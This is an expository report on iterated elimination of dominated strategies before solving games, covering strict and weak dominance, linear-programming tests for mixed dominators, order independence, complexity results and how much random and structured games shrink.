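# Iterated Removal of Dominated Strategies Before Solving a Game: Complexity and Limits

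## Dominance, equilibrium and why deleting strategies is safe

A strategy is dominated if the same player has another strategy that gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A player has no reason to choose a dominated strategy, so an analyst can remove it. Other strategies may then become dominated in the smaller game, so the analyst repeats the process until no dominated strategies remain. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Nash (1951) already noted in *Non-Cooperative Games*, the paper that introduced the field's central notion of a solution, that removing one player's strategies may make it possible to remove another's. Computer scientists now use the procedure mostly as preprocessing, to shrink a game quickly before a slower algorithm solves it.

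How well iterated removal of dominated strategies works depends on how the game is written down. For a game written as a table of payoffs, removal is usually quick and its effects are well understood. But many games worth solving, such as poker, are written as trees of moves in which players cannot see everything. For these games, removal can take more computation than solving the game without it, or leave the tree as large as before.

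### Games written as tables

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a finite list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. With two players this is a payoff matrix. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds both payoffs, the row player's first. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, use this small one:

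| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

U, D, L and R are pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, such as U with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.7. A player judges a mixed strategy by its average payoff.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for each player, pure or mixed, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy alone. In the matrix above, U against L is an equilibrium because the row player would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to D, and the column player would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to R. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though sometimes only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, the usual example, two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny if the faces match, the other if they differ. Whichever faces they show, the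 loser would have done better by turning the coin over, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability 1/2. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In this report, solving a game means finding a Nash equilibrium of it.

### Strict, weak and very weak dominance

Take two strategies of the same player, *s* and *d*. Strategy *s* strictly dominates *d* if it gives a higher payoff against every combination of the opponents' strategies. It weakly dominates *d* if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination. It very weakly dominates *d* if it never gives a lower payoff, so two strategies with identical payoffs very weakly dominate each other. The names vary, and *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (Pauly, 2018) uses "dominance" and "weak dominance" for what are called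 weak and very weak dominance here. The dominating strategy may also be mixed, which takes a little more work to detect.

It is enough to compare *s* and *d* against the opponents' pure strategies. The payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure ones, so if *s* has a higher payoff than *d* against all the pure strategies, it also has a higher payoff against any mixed strategy.

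In the matrix above, column R gives the column player 0 in both rows and column L gives 1 in both, so L strictly dominates R. Neither row is dominated at first, because U is better against L and D is better against R. Once R is deleted, U gives the row player 1 and D gives 0, so D is deleted too. The only remaining cell, U against L, is the equilibrium. Deleting D requires the extra assumption that the row player trusts the column player not to pick R. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that this still requires less rationality from the players than Nash equilibrium does, and they count that as a reason to study dominance for its own sake.

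### Why the deletion is safe

Suppose an analyst deletes *d* because *s* dominates it, even if only very weakly, and *s* stays in the game. Take any equilibrium of the smaller game, and write σ for the strategy it gives to the player who lost *d* and τ for the strategies it gives to everyone else. Now put *d* back. The other players have exactly the options they had before, so none of them can gain by deviating. The player in question has one new option, and with *u* for that player's expected payoff,

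*u*(*d*, τ) ≤ *u*(*s*, τ) ≤ *u*(σ, τ).

The first inequality holds because *s* dominates *d*. The second holds because *s* was available in the smaller game, where σ was already a best reply. So switching to *d* brings no gain, and the equilibrium of the smaller game is an equilibrium of the original. If the analyst deleted several strategies, the same argument can be repeated while restoring them one at a time in reverse order. This works even if *s* itself was deleted later, because *s* was still available when *d* was deleted.

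That last condition is easy to violate by accident. An analyst can delete every strictly dominated strategy at once and reach the same result, but this is not safe with very weak dominance. Two duplicate strategies very weakly dominate each other, so either can be deleted, but Pauly notes that deleting both together can leave a player with no strategies.

The proof guarantees that any equilibrium a solver finds in the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original game. Whether the reduced game keeps all of the original's equilibria depends on the kind of dominance.

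Deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. If a player gave a strictly dominated strategy *d* positive probability, they could earn more by moving that probability to the strategy that dominates it, so no equilibrium uses *d*. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore lies within the surviving strategies, and it remains an equilibrium there because deletion only removes possible deviations.

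Weak elimination can lose some, as one of Nash's own examples shows:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria. At (b, β) each player gets 0, and a player who switched alone would still get 0. Nash gave (b, β) as an example of instability. Strategy a weakly dominates b because it gives more against α and the same against β, and α weakly dominates β in the same way. Deleting b and then β leaves only (a, α), where each player gets 1, so the equilibrium (b, β) is lost.

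That loss is harmless if the goal is to find any one equilibrium, but it matters if the goal is to list them all, find the best one for a particular player, or determine whether a given strategy ever occurs in equilibrium.

### What the deletion saves

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the input. Linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, has had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and Conitzer and Sandholm explain in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield one for them all. Nobody has such an algorithm. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's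 AI model Claude, report subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. As Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, these algorithms save polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which leaves them far from polynomial time. P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms but are the ones that parallel computers are least likely to speed up.

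Linear programming can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. In the linear program, the row player chooses a probability for each row to maximise a number *v*, provided that the mixture earns at least *v* on average against every column.

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete when the game need not be zero-sum. PPAD is, roughly, the class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same combinatorial reason that every game has an equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the problem cannot be NP-complete, because NP contains yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. PPAD-completeness is about as close to NP-completeness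 as such a problem can come. Zero-sum games with three players are at least as hard as general two-player games, because any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who has no choices and absorbs everyone else's gains and losses.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small tolerance by deviating, makes the problem only somewhat easier. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best known polynomial-time algorithm for two players guarantees a tolerance of about 0.31, nearly a third of the payoff range. Deng and colleagues proved that for any fixed tolerance below 1, there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem, provided that PPAD problems need close to exponential time.

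Testing for dominance takes little computation compared with solving a game, so Turocy (2010), in *Software for Solving Noncooperative Strategic Form Games*, recommends elimination. Gambit, the software package Turocy describes, automates it. One common way to find equilibria is to test possible supports, where a player's support is the set of pure strategies that the player uses with positive probability. A player with *k* strategies has 2^*k* − 1 possible supports, so each deleted strategy roughly halves the work. Two players with twenty strategies each have about a trillion pairs of supports, and deleting five strategies from each player leaves about a billion. According to *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes another package for drawing and solving games, programs that list every equilibrium of a game in matrix form take prohibitively long beyond 25 or 30 strategies per player,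 so a modest reduction can determine whether a game can be solved in practice.

The case for deleting dominated strategies first is weaker in two-player zero-sum games, because the linear program can already be solved in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. Deletion makes the program smaller, but it saves time overall only if finding the dominated strategies takes less time than the smaller program saves.

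### Games written as trees

A game in extensive form is a tree of moves. Each position belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a move, and each endpoint lists the payoffs. *Game Theory Explorer* includes a small example called the "threat game". Player 1 can play B or T, and T ends the game with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. After B, player 2 can play r, which gives each player 2, or l, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 less than 2.

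In a tree, a pure strategy is a complete plan that names a move for every situation the player might face. Listing the plans of both players turns any tree into a matrix. Here each player has two plans, and the matrix is:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 0, less than 2 | 2, 2 |

The row for T has the same payoffs in both columns, because player 2's plan makes no difference if player 1 stops the game. Game trees often produce such ties, which weak dominance allows and strict dominance does not. Strategy r weakly dominates l because it pays player 2 more after B and the same after T. Yet the game has equilibria in which player 2 threatens to play l with probability at least one half, player 1 therefore stops the game, and player 2 gets 3. Deleting l removes the threat, so player 1 plays B and player 2 gets 2. In Nash's example the deletion removed an equilibrium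 that was bad for both players, but here it removes the equilibria that player 2 likes best.

A game represents hidden information with information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (Ferrando and Kohn, 2026) models a single batter's turn against a pitcher. The pitcher picks one of eight pitches, the batter decides whether to swing without knowing which it is, and chance settles the result. The batter's eight possible positions form one information set, so the batter must make the same choice, or use the same lottery, in all of them. The players also have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did earlier, so by the second pitch the batter knows what the first one was.

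The matrix for such a tree can be exponentially larger than the tree itself. A plan fixes a move at every information set, so the number of plans is the product of the numbers of moves at those sets. With *k* information sets and two moves at each, a player has 2^*k* plans, which is 1,024 for ten information sets and over a billion for thirty. If the baseball duel stops after two pitches, the whole tree has about 4,500 positions. The batter has one information set on the first pitch and 32 on the second, one for each way in which the first can leave the duel undecided (eight pitches, swing or no swing, ball or strike). With two moves at each of these 33 sets, the batter has more than eight billion plans. For the full duel of up to six pitches, Ferrando and Kohn put the upper bound at 32^6 information sets, about a billion, and the number of the batter's plans at 2 raised to that power. A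 linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its input, but here the input is too large to write down.

If a player's own first move makes a later information set unreachable, plans that differ only in what they prescribe there always have the same payoffs. Merging these redundant plans amounts to deleting duplicates by very weak dominance. In a larger example from *Game Theory Explorer*, merging cuts the matrix from 8 by 16 plans to 5 by 12. Merging cannot help where an opponent's moves or chance determine which of several information sets a player reaches, because the player needs a move ready for each of them and the combinations multiply as before. The reduced matrix can therefore also grow exponentially, as *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) notes.

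Solvers can avoid building the matrix by using the sequence form, which relies on a theorem about behavioural strategies. A behavioural strategy uses a separate lottery at each information set instead of one lottery over complete plans, and Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using one. The sequence form describes a player's strategy by the probabilities of the player's possible sequences of moves through the tree, and there are never more sequences than positions. In the 5 by 12 example, the second player's mixed strategies have eleven independent probabilities, while the sequence form has four. For a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the sequence form gives a linear program whose size grows linearly with the tree.

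For the games that are easiest to solve, listing every plan in the matrix to look for dominated ones would take far more computation than solving the whole game. The proof that deletion is safe still covers those plans, but to be useful in a tree, deletion has to work on the tree itself, by removing moves at information sets.

Nash did something similar by hand in 1951. His paper ends with a three-player poker game in which each player holds one card, either high or low. He found the matrix clumsy for this game, so he described play by the probability of each act in each situation, such as opening the betting on a low card. He left out passing with a high card at the last chance to bet, which is pointless, and that left fourteen probabilities. He eliminated four of them using dominance and a few arguments by contradiction, eliminated six more by contradiction alone, and solved a system of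 equations for the last four.

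## A payoff matrix with strict dominance

To test whether one pure strategy strictly dominates another, a computer compares their payoffs entry by entry. In a game with *m* rows and *n* columns, comparing two rows takes at most *n* steps, and there are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of rows to try. That is quick, but it misses every strategy that only a mixture dominates. Here are the payoffs of a row player with three strategies (the column player's payoffs do not matter yet):

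| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 5 |

T gives less than M against R, and B gives less than M against L, so neither dominates M. But a player who chooses between T and B with a fair coin gets 3 on average against either column, more than the 2 from M. The right mixture is easy to guess in this game but not in one with hundreds of rows, and there are infinitely many mixtures to choose from.

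### A linear program for mixed dominators

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that one linear program settles the matter for any given strategy. The first step is to add a constant to all of the player's payoffs so that they are positive. This changes no comparison between strategies. Each row that might help to dominate M then gets a weight, and the program is:

minimise *p*(T) + *p*(B)

subject to 5*p*(T) + *p*(B) ≥ 2 and *p*(T) + 5*p*(B) ≥ 2, with no weight below 0.

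Each column has one constraint, and the weights do not have to add up to 1. The solution has the smallest total weight that at least matches M's payoff in both columns. Adding the two constraints gives 6(*p*(T) + *p*(B)) ≥ 4, so the total is at least 2/3, and weights of 1/3 each achieve it.

A minimum below 1 proves that some mixture strictly dominates M. Playing T and B with probability 1/3 each already matches M's payoffs and leaves a probability of 1/3 to assign. Every payoff is positive, so assigning the remainder to any row raises the expected payoff in every column. If it all goes to T, the mixture plays T with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. It then earns 11/3 against L and 7/3 against R, both more than the 2 that M earns.

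The converse also holds. If a mixture strictly dominates M, its weights add up to 1 and its payoff is higher than M's in every column. A small enough reduction in one of its positive weights therefore violates no constraint and brings the total below 1. So the minimum is below 1 exactly when M is strictly dominated.

The test uses total weight because linear programs allow "at least" but not "more than". Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh instead keep the weights adding up to 1 and maximise the margin by which the mixture beats M in every column. M is strictly dominated exactly when the best margin is above 0. For the matrix above, the best margin is 1, and the fair coin achieves it. A mixture with the best margin is never itself strictly dominated, since anything that beat it in every column would have a larger margin.

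A linear program with an optimal solution always has one with no more non-zero weights than constraints. A mixture of two rows is therefore always enough if the opponent has two strategies, and a mixture of ten is enough if the opponent has ten. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) proves a tight bound on the number of strategies needed. It also reviews an older theorem of David Pearce's, that in a two-player game the strategies that survive iterated strict elimination are exactly the rationalizable ones, those a player could defend as a best reply to some belief about an opponent who reasons in the same way. M is not rationalizable. If the opponent plays L with probability *q*, T earns 1 + 4*q* and B earns 5 − 4*q*. One of these is always at least 3, so M is never a best reply.

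Running a linear program to test each strategy for dominance is hard to justify in a two-player zero-sum game, because one linear program of about the same size already finds an equilibrium.

### The order of deletion

After deleting M, the analyst checks the remaining strategies for dominance again. If several are strictly dominated at any step, the order of deletion does not affect the final matrix.

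Suppose two analysts, Ann and Bob, start from the same game, and Ann stops while her game still contains strategies that Bob has deleted. Let *x* be the first of these that Bob deleted. Everything Bob deleted before *x* is also gone from Ann's game, so every opposing strategy left in her game was still present when Bob deleted *x*. The mixture that dominated *x* for Bob therefore still does better than *x* against all of them. If Ann deleted a strategy in that mixture, she did so because another mixture strictly dominated it, and that other mixture can replace it. (If the replacement contains *x*, dropping *x* and scaling up the remaining weights leaves a mixture that still dominates *x*.) So *x* is still strictly dominated in Ann's game, and she stopped too early.

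*Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* derives this result and several like it from Newman's Lemma. The lemma states that if a process always ends, and any two single steps from the same point can be followed by further steps that lead to a common point, then every complete run ends in the same place. *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies* (1990) gives conditions under which the reduced game is unique. Strict dominance meets these conditions, but weak dominance in general does not.

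Because the order of deletion does not affect the result, an analyst needs to try only one sequence. Each deletion removes at least one strategy, so there are fewer than *m* + *n* deletions. Between deletions, the analyst tests at most *m* + *n* strategies, using one linear program for each. The procedure therefore solves fewer than (*m* + *n*)² linear programs and runs in polynomial time.

### Counting obstructions

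If the dominating strategies must be pure, the procedure needs no linear programs and runs faster. The obvious method compares all pairs of rows and all pairs of columns, deletes a dominated strategy, and starts again, which takes on the order of (*m* + *n*)⁴ steps. Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1988) reduced this to (*m* + *n*)³ in *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games*. Their method is for very weak dominance, but a small change adapts it to strict dominance.

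For each ordered pair of rows, the computer stores the number of columns that stop the first row from dominating the second. It does the same for pairs of columns, counting rows. When a count is zero, the second strategy in the pair can be deleted. After deleting a row, the computer goes through the pairs of columns and subtracts one from each count that included that row, instead of comparing the columns again.

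In the two-by-two game from the previous section, with rows U and D, no row stops L from dominating R, so the count for that pair is 0 and we delete R. One column, R, stops U from dominating D, so the count for that pair is 1. Deleting R lowers it to 0, so we delete D too. In a game with 300 strategies on each side, updating the counts instead of recomputing them reduces the work by a factor of roughly 600.

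Knuth and colleagues also proved that deciding whether elimination removes a given strategy is P-complete, even in zero-sum games, so using many processors at once probably wouldn't make it much faster. Testing a matrix once for pure dominators is easy to split up, because each pair of strategies can go to a different processor. But a deletion in one round may depend on a deletion in the round before.

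The proof turns a logic circuit into a game. A monotone circuit is a network of "and" and "or" gates with fixed true and false inputs, and computing its output is a standard P-complete problem. In the game, each "and" gate gets a row and each "or" gate a column, and elimination deletes a gate's row or column exactly when the gate's output is true. The row for an "and" gate has a 3 in the columns of its two inputs, a −3 in the column of every "or" gate that it feeds into, and a 0 in the columns of the other "or" gates. One extra row has a 1 in every column. It can dominate the "and" row only after both columns with a 3 are deleted, which happens only if both inputs are true. The column for an "or" gate has a −3 in each of its two input rows. The game is zero-sum, so these entries are gains for the column player, and they prevent the column from being deleted until one of the two rows is. One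 of several extra columns then dominates it. Eliminating strategies in this game amounts to evaluating the circuit gate by gate, so a drastic parallel speed-up for elimination would give one for every problem in P.

Pauly found a mistake in their supporting claim that very weak elimination always leaves the same game up to the order of rows and columns. The claim is false in general, but Pauly proved that the zero-sum problem is still in P, so the P-completeness result stands. Pauly also extended the result to strict dominance, where three payoff values are enough for P-completeness, or four if the game is zero-sum. With only the payoffs 0 and 1, the problem is easier because one row can strictly dominate another only if the first is all 1s and the second is all 0s. It then reduces to following paths in a graph, which parallel computers can do efficiently.

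When mixed strategies can be dominators, even one round of elimination is hard to parallelize. Knuth and colleagues point out that testing for a single such elimination is equivalent to linear programming, which is P-complete.

### Mixtures of only a few strategies

An analyst might want every dominating mixture to use only a few strategies, because a short mixture is easier to explain and check, and it shows clearly which strategies are responsible for the dominance. Conitzer and Sandholm add that dominance by a single pure strategy convinces even a risk-averse player, since that strategy gives a higher payoff in every case, not just on average.

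Finding the dominating mixture that uses the fewest pure strategies is NP-complete. The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks whether a small number of given sets can together cover a larger one. The strategy under test has a payoff of 1 in every column, and each other row has a large payoff in the columns it covers and 0 elsewhere. A mixture that leaves a column uncovered has a payoff of 0 there and cannot dominate, so the rows in a short dominating mixture form a small cover.

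If the limit is a fixed number *k*, a single test is easy again, because a computer can try every group of *k* rows with the linear program. Repeated elimination is another matter, since a limit on the mixtures destroys order independence. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with a game of five rows and three columns:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 7, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **r2** | 0, 0 | 7, 1 | 0, 0 |
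| **r3** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | −0.1, 0 |
| **r4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **r5** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the paper's version, r3 has a payoff of 0 in the last column, which only ties with the mixture meant to dominate it. The entry here is −0.1 to make the dominance strict.

Suppose a dominating mixture may use at most two rows. An even mixture of r3 and r4 gives payoffs of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.45 and strictly dominates r5. An even mixture of r1 and r2 gives 3.5, 3.5 and 0 and strictly dominates r3. An analyst who deletes r5 first can then delete r3, leaving three rows. An analyst who deletes r3 first is left with four, because no mixture of two remaining rows dominates r5. Playing r1 and r2 with probability 1/4 each and r4 with probability 1/2 would dominate r5, but that mixture uses three rows.

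The argument about Ann and Bob fails here. It replaces a deleted strategy with the mixture that dominated it, and replacing r3 with a mixture of r1 and r2 turns a mixture of two rows into a mixture of three.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that when a dominating mixture can use at most three rows, it is NP-complete to decide whether some order of deletion removes a given strategy. They encode a logical formula as a game in which each variable has two rows, one for "true" and one for "false". Deleting either row requires a mixture that contains the other, so at most one of them can be deleted. The choice of which row to delete sets the variable's value, and the target strategy can be deleted only if these values make the formula true.

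A solver can avoid these problems by setting no limit. The unrestricted linear program finds every dominator that the restricted test would find, and it restores order independence. The hardness matters to someone who needs a short justification for each deletion.

### Deleting mixed strategies

So far the analyst has deleted only pure strategies, though a player may also choose a mixed one. Conitzer and Sandholm explain why deleting mixed strategies never leads to further deletions. Suppose *d* does better than *s* against some mixed strategy of the opponent. Then *d* must also do better than *s* against at least one of the pure strategies in that mixture. That pure strategy stays in the game when only the mixture is deleted, so *s* still does not dominate *d*.

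A mixed strategy can nevertheless be dominated when none of its ingredients is. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, give an example, shown here with the middle row renamed V and the row player's payoff from D raised slightly to 2.5:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **V** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 0 |

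An even mixture of L and C strictly dominates R. Once R is removed, no pure strategy is dominated and the usual procedure stops. But D now strictly dominates an even mixture of U and V, because D yields 2.5 against both L and C while the mixture yields 2. More generally, the player can improve any strategy that uses both U and V by moving a small, equal amount of probability from each to D. This was not true before R was removed, because U and V both yield 4 against R.

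Echenique and Friedenberg proved that if the deletion of pure strategies ends after round *k*, the deletion of mixed strategies ends after round *k* or round *k* + 1. This holds even for many games with infinitely many strategies.

The extra round deletes no rows or columns from the matrix given to a solver, but it does rule out some equilibria. No equilibrium strategy is strictly dominated, so in this game the row player never uses both U and V in an equilibrium, and a search for equilibria can skip every support that contains both.

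### How far matrices shrink

How much elimination removes depends mostly on the shape of the matrix and on where its payoffs come from. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, calculated this for games with random payoffs. In their model, every ranking of a player's strategies is equally likely against each strategy of the opponent, and the rankings are independent. They count a strategy as dominated only if a pure strategy dominates it.

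With two rows and *n* columns of random payoffs, elimination removes most columns when *n* is large. If the columns are sorted from worst to best for the column player in the first row, a column survives the first round only if its payoff in the second row is higher than that of every column after it. The last column always survives, the one before it survives with probability 1/2, the one before that with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of survivors is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is close to the natural logarithm of *n*. Out of a thousand columns, seven or eight remain on average.

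Even so, elimination rarely solves the game outright. It leaves a single cell with probability about 2/√(π*n*), or 3.6% for a thousand columns. Usually several columns survive, and a row can then be deleted only if the other row beats it in all of them.

Adding rows quickly undoes the effect, because a dominating column must be better in every row. In a random game with 20 rows and a thousand columns, more than 99.9% of the columns survive the first round on average. For square games, Alon and colleagues show that the probability that either player has a dominated strategy is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)/2^*n*, which is below one in a thousand for a 20 by 20 game. Nearly all columns disappear when the number of rows is well below the logarithm of the number of columns, and nearly all stay when it is somewhat above.

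Mixed dominators delete more strategies, so the linear program could remove more than these figures show. However, Alon and colleagues report that the main conclusions also hold for rationalizability, and therefore for mixed dominators in two-player games. The procedure often leaves most strategies in place, rarely ends in a single outcome, and takes many rounds when it does.

Structured games can behave very differently from games with random payoffs. In a textbook example, two ice-cream sellers each choose one of seven spots along a beach. One customer stands at each spot and walks to the nearer seller, and the sellers split a customer who is equally far from both. Spot 2 strictly dominates spot 1, since moving one step inward always gains customers, and spot 6 likewise dominates spot 7. Spot 3 does not dominate spot 2 at first, because spot 2 is better against a seller at spot 1, but it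 does once the end spots are gone. After three rounds, only the middle spot is left for each seller, so the 7 by 7 matrix is reduced to a single cell. With 99 spots, this takes 49 rounds. The strategies in games like this have an order, with the extreme ones worst, and random payoffs remove that order.

So there is no typical amount of shrinkage. The results for random games suggest that a test for pure dominators will probably find nothing in a square matrix without visible structure, but the test takes so little computation that it is still worth running.

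### Dominance inside a search over supports

Elimination can still be useful in a game where no strategy is dominated at the start. *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) applies it repeatedly during a search over supports. Once the search fixes the set of strategies that one player may use, the other player faces a much smaller game, in which many strategies that were undominated in the full game become dominated.

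Their two-player algorithm tries small supports first, and supports of equal size before unequal ones. For each candidate support of the row player, it takes these steps:

1. It discards every column that is strictly dominated when only the rows in the support count.
2. It checks whether any row in the support is strictly dominated against the columns that remain, and if so moves on to the next support.
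3. It goes through the possible supports of the column player among the remaining columns, and repeats the check on the rows for each.
4. If no row fails the check, it solves a linear program to see whether these two supports have an equilibrium.

The algorithm can safely discard these columns because a column that is strictly dominated against the row player's support cannot be a best reply to any mixture over that support. It therefore never misses an equilibrium. It could miss one if it also discarded weakly dominated columns, as in Nash's example.

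The results of Alon and colleagues explain why this works so well with small supports. A random game with 300 strategies per player almost certainly has no dominated strategy to begin with. But if the row player uses only two rows, about six of the 300 columns survive on average. This reduces the number of possible column pairs from 44,850 to about 19 on average. For supports of two strategies each, that cuts the number of combinations from two billion to under a million, even before the check on the rows.

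Porter and colleagues compared their algorithm, which searches over supports, with Lemke–Howson, the standard method for two-player games since 1964. They used games from GAMUT, a program that generates many of the kinds of games researchers study, and gave each algorithm up to 30 minutes per game. On 300-strategy games, their algorithm had the lower median time in every class they plotted. On random games, it solved every instance up to 1,000 strategies, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600 and ran out of time on some with only 100.

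The comparison used Gambit's version of Lemke–Howson, which removes weakly dominated strategies first, but this did not close the gap. Removing them could hardly have helped on random games, because the chance that any pure strategy dominates another in a 100 by 100 game is less than one in 10^25.

The search's advantage comes only partly from dominance. Many of the test games have a pure equilibrium, which the search finds almost immediately because it starts with supports of one strategy each. The comparison does not separate the effect of this starting point from the effect of discarding columns. Lemke–Howson also ran on slower mathematical software, though Porter and colleagues judged the difference too small to explain the results.

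The search does badly when the players' interests are strongly but not completely opposed. In games where the two players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.9, neither algorithm solved any instance. Such games have few equilibria, and these tend to use about half of each player's strategies, so trying small supports first doesn't help. At a correlation of −1, the game is zero-sum and linear programming solves it easily.

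For games with more than two players, Porter and colleagues' algorithm runs iterated elimination each time the search fixes another player's support. The elimination stops when nothing more can be deleted or some player has no possible support left. On random six-player games, the algorithm solved most instances at sizes where two established methods solved none.

### A criterion between dominance and equilibrium

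Some strategies are not dominated but still appear in no equilibrium. The two researchers behind the dominance program above later proposed a criterion that can detect some of them without solving the whole game. Their example concerns three rows, r2, r3 and r4, and two columns, c3 and c4. By switching from r2 to r3, the row player gains 1 if the opponent plays c3 and loses 2 otherwise, so r3 is worth playing only if the opponent plays c3 at least two thirds of the time. In turn, c3 is worth playing only if the row player chooses r4 at least two thirds of the time, and r4 only if the column player chooses c4 at least two thirds of the time. An equilibrium that uses r3 would require the opponent to play c3 and c4 at least two thirds of the time each, which is impossible. So no equilibrium uses r3, although r2 does not dominate it.

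The general criterion uses two sets of strategies for each player. One contains the strategies that may serve as better alternatives, like r2, and the other contains the strategies whose probabilities are tracked in the argument, like r3, r4, c3 and c4. The criterion is the same as strict dominance when the sets are smallest, and it eliminates exactly the strategies that no equilibrium uses when they are largest.

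The criterion can eliminate more strategies when the sets are larger, but the test is coNP-complete in general, so showing that a strategy cannot be eliminated is as hard as the NP-complete problems. A computer can carry out the test by solving a linear program with an added yes-or-no variable for each tracked strategy. The running time grows exponentially only in the number of tracked strategies, so the test is practical when there are few of them.

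Unlike a dominated strategy, a strategy that fails this test cannot simply be deleted. Take this game:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The game's only equilibrium is D against M, so the criterion with the largest sets eliminates R. Without R, however, U against L is also an equilibrium, whereas in the original game the column player would switch from L to R and get 4 instead of 2. The earlier proof that deletion is safe relied on a surviving strategy that does at least as well as the deleted one, and no such strategy exists here. A solver can use the criterion to skip every support that contains R, but it has to keep R in the matrix when checking whether a player could gain by switching.

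## A payoff matrix with weak dominance

Weak dominance deletes some strategies that strict dominance leaves in place, but the strategies that remain at the end can depend on the order of deletion. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with two rows and three columns:

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

L gives the column player 1 in both rows, while M and R give 0, so an analyst can delete M and R at any time. For the row player, U and D tie against L, D is better against M, and U is better against R, so neither row dominates the other at first. If the analyst deletes M first, U weakly dominates D, and deleting D and then R leaves U against L. If the analyst deletes R first, D weakly dominates U, and the process ends with D against L. If the analyst deletes both M and R before comparing the rows, both rows remain, because they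 tie against L.

### How a deletion can prevent another

*On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2010) describes columns as blocking or backing the deletion of a row. Suppose an analyst wants to delete row *d* because of row *s*. A column blocks the deletion if *d* gives the row player a higher payoff than *s* in that column, and backs it if *s* gives the higher payoff. Strict dominance requires every column to back the deletion, while weak dominance requires only that at least one column backs it and none blocks it.

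Deleting a column can therefore make a later deletion possible, by removing the last column that blocks it, or impossible, by removing the last column that backs it. In the example, M blocks the deletion of D and R backs it. Under strict dominance, a deletion never becomes impossible, because every remaining column still backs it. The argument about Ann and Bob relied on this, so it fails for weak dominance.

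The order of deletion can greatly affect the size of the final game. One example is a game with 100 rows and two columns, L and R, in which the column player always gets 1 from L and 0 from R. The row player gets 1 from every row against L. Against R, the row player gets 100 from the first row, 99 from the second, and so on down to 1. Deleting the weakly dominated rows first, then R, leaves a single cell, but deleting R first leaves 100 rows that all give the row player 1.

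The order of deletion can also change the final payoffs. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, both players get 1 whatever the order. If the column player's payoff for U against L is raised from 1 to 3, all the deletions still work, but the column player ends up with 3 after deleting M first and 1 after deleting R first.

Very weak dominance does not require a strictly better payoff in any column, so it would delete 99 of the 100 tied rows. The result can still depend on the order of deletion. Pauly (2016), in *The Computational Complexity of Iterated Elimination of Dominated Strategies*, gives a counterexample with one row and two columns. The column player gets 0 from both columns, and the row player gets 0 in one and 1 in the other. The analyst may delete either column, and the row player's final payoff depends on which one is deleted.

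### Following one order and asking about all of them

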